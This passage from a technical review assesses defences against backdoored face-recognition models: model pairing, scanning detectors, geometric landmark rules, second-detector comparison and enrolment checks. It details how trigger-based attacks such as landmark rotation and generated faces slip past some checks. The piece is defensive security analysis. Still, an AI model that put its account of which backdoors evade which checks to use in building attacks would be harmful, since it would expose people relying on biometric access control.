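This perfect result comes from favourable conditions. Unnervik and Marcel started all the networks from the same pretrained weights and retrained only the last two layers, including the one they examined. A buyer would not know which layer to check. The training also emphasised pictures of the impostor and the victim. A clean network has no such pair, so the method may have detected this emphasis instead of the backdoor.

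The method also requires the clean part of the training data and many clean networks of the same design. It is therefore unlikely to help buyers, who would have little reason to buy an extractor if they could train 18 of them on millions of pictures.

Unnervik and colleagues published model pairing, and tested it on open-set extractors, a year before Voth and colleagues warned that no defence existed for open-set recognition. The warning was too broad, but it was closer to the truth for All-to-One attacks. Early Identity Pruning has since worked against these attacks, but only a developer who controls the training can use it. Model pairing is the most promising option for the buyer of a finished extractor, though its success against All-to-One attacks is still a prediction.

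### Checks on the face detector

In their detector paper, Le Roux and colleagues propose several protections but report no tests of them. Against Face Generation Attacks, they suggest ODSCAN and Django, two tools that scan general object detectors for backdoors. They describe these tools as finding triggers that change an object's class or hide it. A Face Generation Attack instead makes the detector report a face where there is none, so it is unclear how well the scans would work. Le Roux and colleagues know of no tool designed for landmark attacks.

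They also suggest simple geometric rules, such as requiring the eyes to be above the nose and the mouth corners below it. This rule would catch the attack that swaps an eye with a mouth corner, but it can miss a 30-degree rotation. In the earlier alignment example, the rotated eyes are 85 and 115 pixels from the top of the picture. If the true nose is at (130, 135) and the true mouth corners are at (108, 165) and (152, 165), the rotation puts the nose 130 pixels from the top and the mouth corners 145 and 167 pixels from the top, which still satisfies the rule.

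Another of their rules requires the mouth to be near the horizontal centre of the face box. The rotation moves the mouth's centre about 32 pixels to the left, a quarter of the width of a 130-pixel face, so this rule could catch the attack. But it would also flag people who really tilt their heads, which is common in unconstrained pictures.

The most useful proposal is to run a second, independent detector, such as the one in the Dlib software library, and compare the results. Le Roux and colleagues did not measure how many attacks this would catch, but *SoK* reports the average distance between each detector's landmarks and MTCNN's, which allows a rough estimate.

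| Detector | Faces | Average distance from MTCNN, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary | 14 |
| Backdoored | Blue patch | 148–150 |
| Backdoored | Strong stripes | 126 |
| Backdoored | Faint stripes | 20 |
| Clean | Glasses, mask pattern or stripes | 23–28 |

A threshold of 70 pixels lies well between the averages for ordinary faces and strong attacks. Ordinary faces average 14 pixels, so at most one in five can exceed 70, and the real share is probably much lower. A threshold low enough to catch attacks that average 20 pixels would flag many people with glasses or other patterns on their faces.

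The faint stripes may have had a low average because they activated the backdoor on only about 5% of the faces. If so, a check on each face would still catch the few successful shifts. The faint attack was also a minor threat, with a survival rate of 7.8% in one simulated pipeline, compared with 93.4% for the stronger stripes.

These figures are an imperfect guide to a running system for two reasons. MTCNN probably processed the pictures before the trigger was added, whereas a second detector at a door would process the trigger too and might make its own mistakes. Distances in pixels also depend on the size of the face. Comparing the slope of the line between the eyes would avoid this dependence on size. In the alignment example, errors of 3.5 pixels in opposite directions at the two eyes change the slope by less than 7 degrees, while the attack changes it by 30. An attacker who moved both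 eyes in the same direction would leave the slope unchanged, so a system should also check the positions.

A generated face is simpler to detect, because the second detector should find no face where the first one reports the trigger as a face. False alarms would come from real faces that the second detector misses. At a door, faces are large and a person whose face was missed could try again, but a camera over a crowd would produce many of these alarms. As with paired extractors, the second detector should be trained on different data from the first.

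### Controls at enrolment

An All-to-One attack fails if the insider cannot enrol with the trigger. A supervisor can ask people to put away notes and remove patches, and should immediately notice someone enrolling a sheet of paper instead of a face, as a Face Generation Attack requires. Ordinary-looking glasses are harder to judge, and a flickering lamp looks steady to the eye. Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found in their surveys that supervision was rare, but they did not measure how often a supervisor would notice a trigger.

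Software can also inspect enrolment pictures. A quality filter that Le Roux and colleagues added to one pipeline let through 70 to 90% of triggered faces. The vision-language models that Wahida and colleagues used on training pictures might do better, and there would be a manageable number of enrolment pictures to check. Searching for the same object next to different faces would help only if several insiders enrolled, or if the system also kept pictures from later visits.

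Le Roux and colleagues leave methods for finding poisoned embeddings to future work. A search of the database for records of unrelated people that match each other could be one such method. Two insiders with the same trigger would have similar embeddings and look like one person enrolled twice. The search needs a strict threshold because a database of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs to compare. A threshold that allowed one false match in 1,000 comparisons would flag about 500 pairs by chance, while one in a million would flag an average of about 0.5.

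This search would miss a lone insider, whose record matches nobody until an impostor shows the trigger.

The record doesn't match the insider's own bare face either, so an operator could require a second picture with nothing on or near the face and compare it with the record. In the first All-to-One example, Anna's triggered record was (0, −1, 0). Her second picture would have the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), with a similarity of −0.6 to the record, and the system could refuse the enrolment. Comparing the record with her passport photograph would also work. Neither comparison would stop UniID, because its record also matches the insider's bare face, so somebody still has to look at the enrolment picture.
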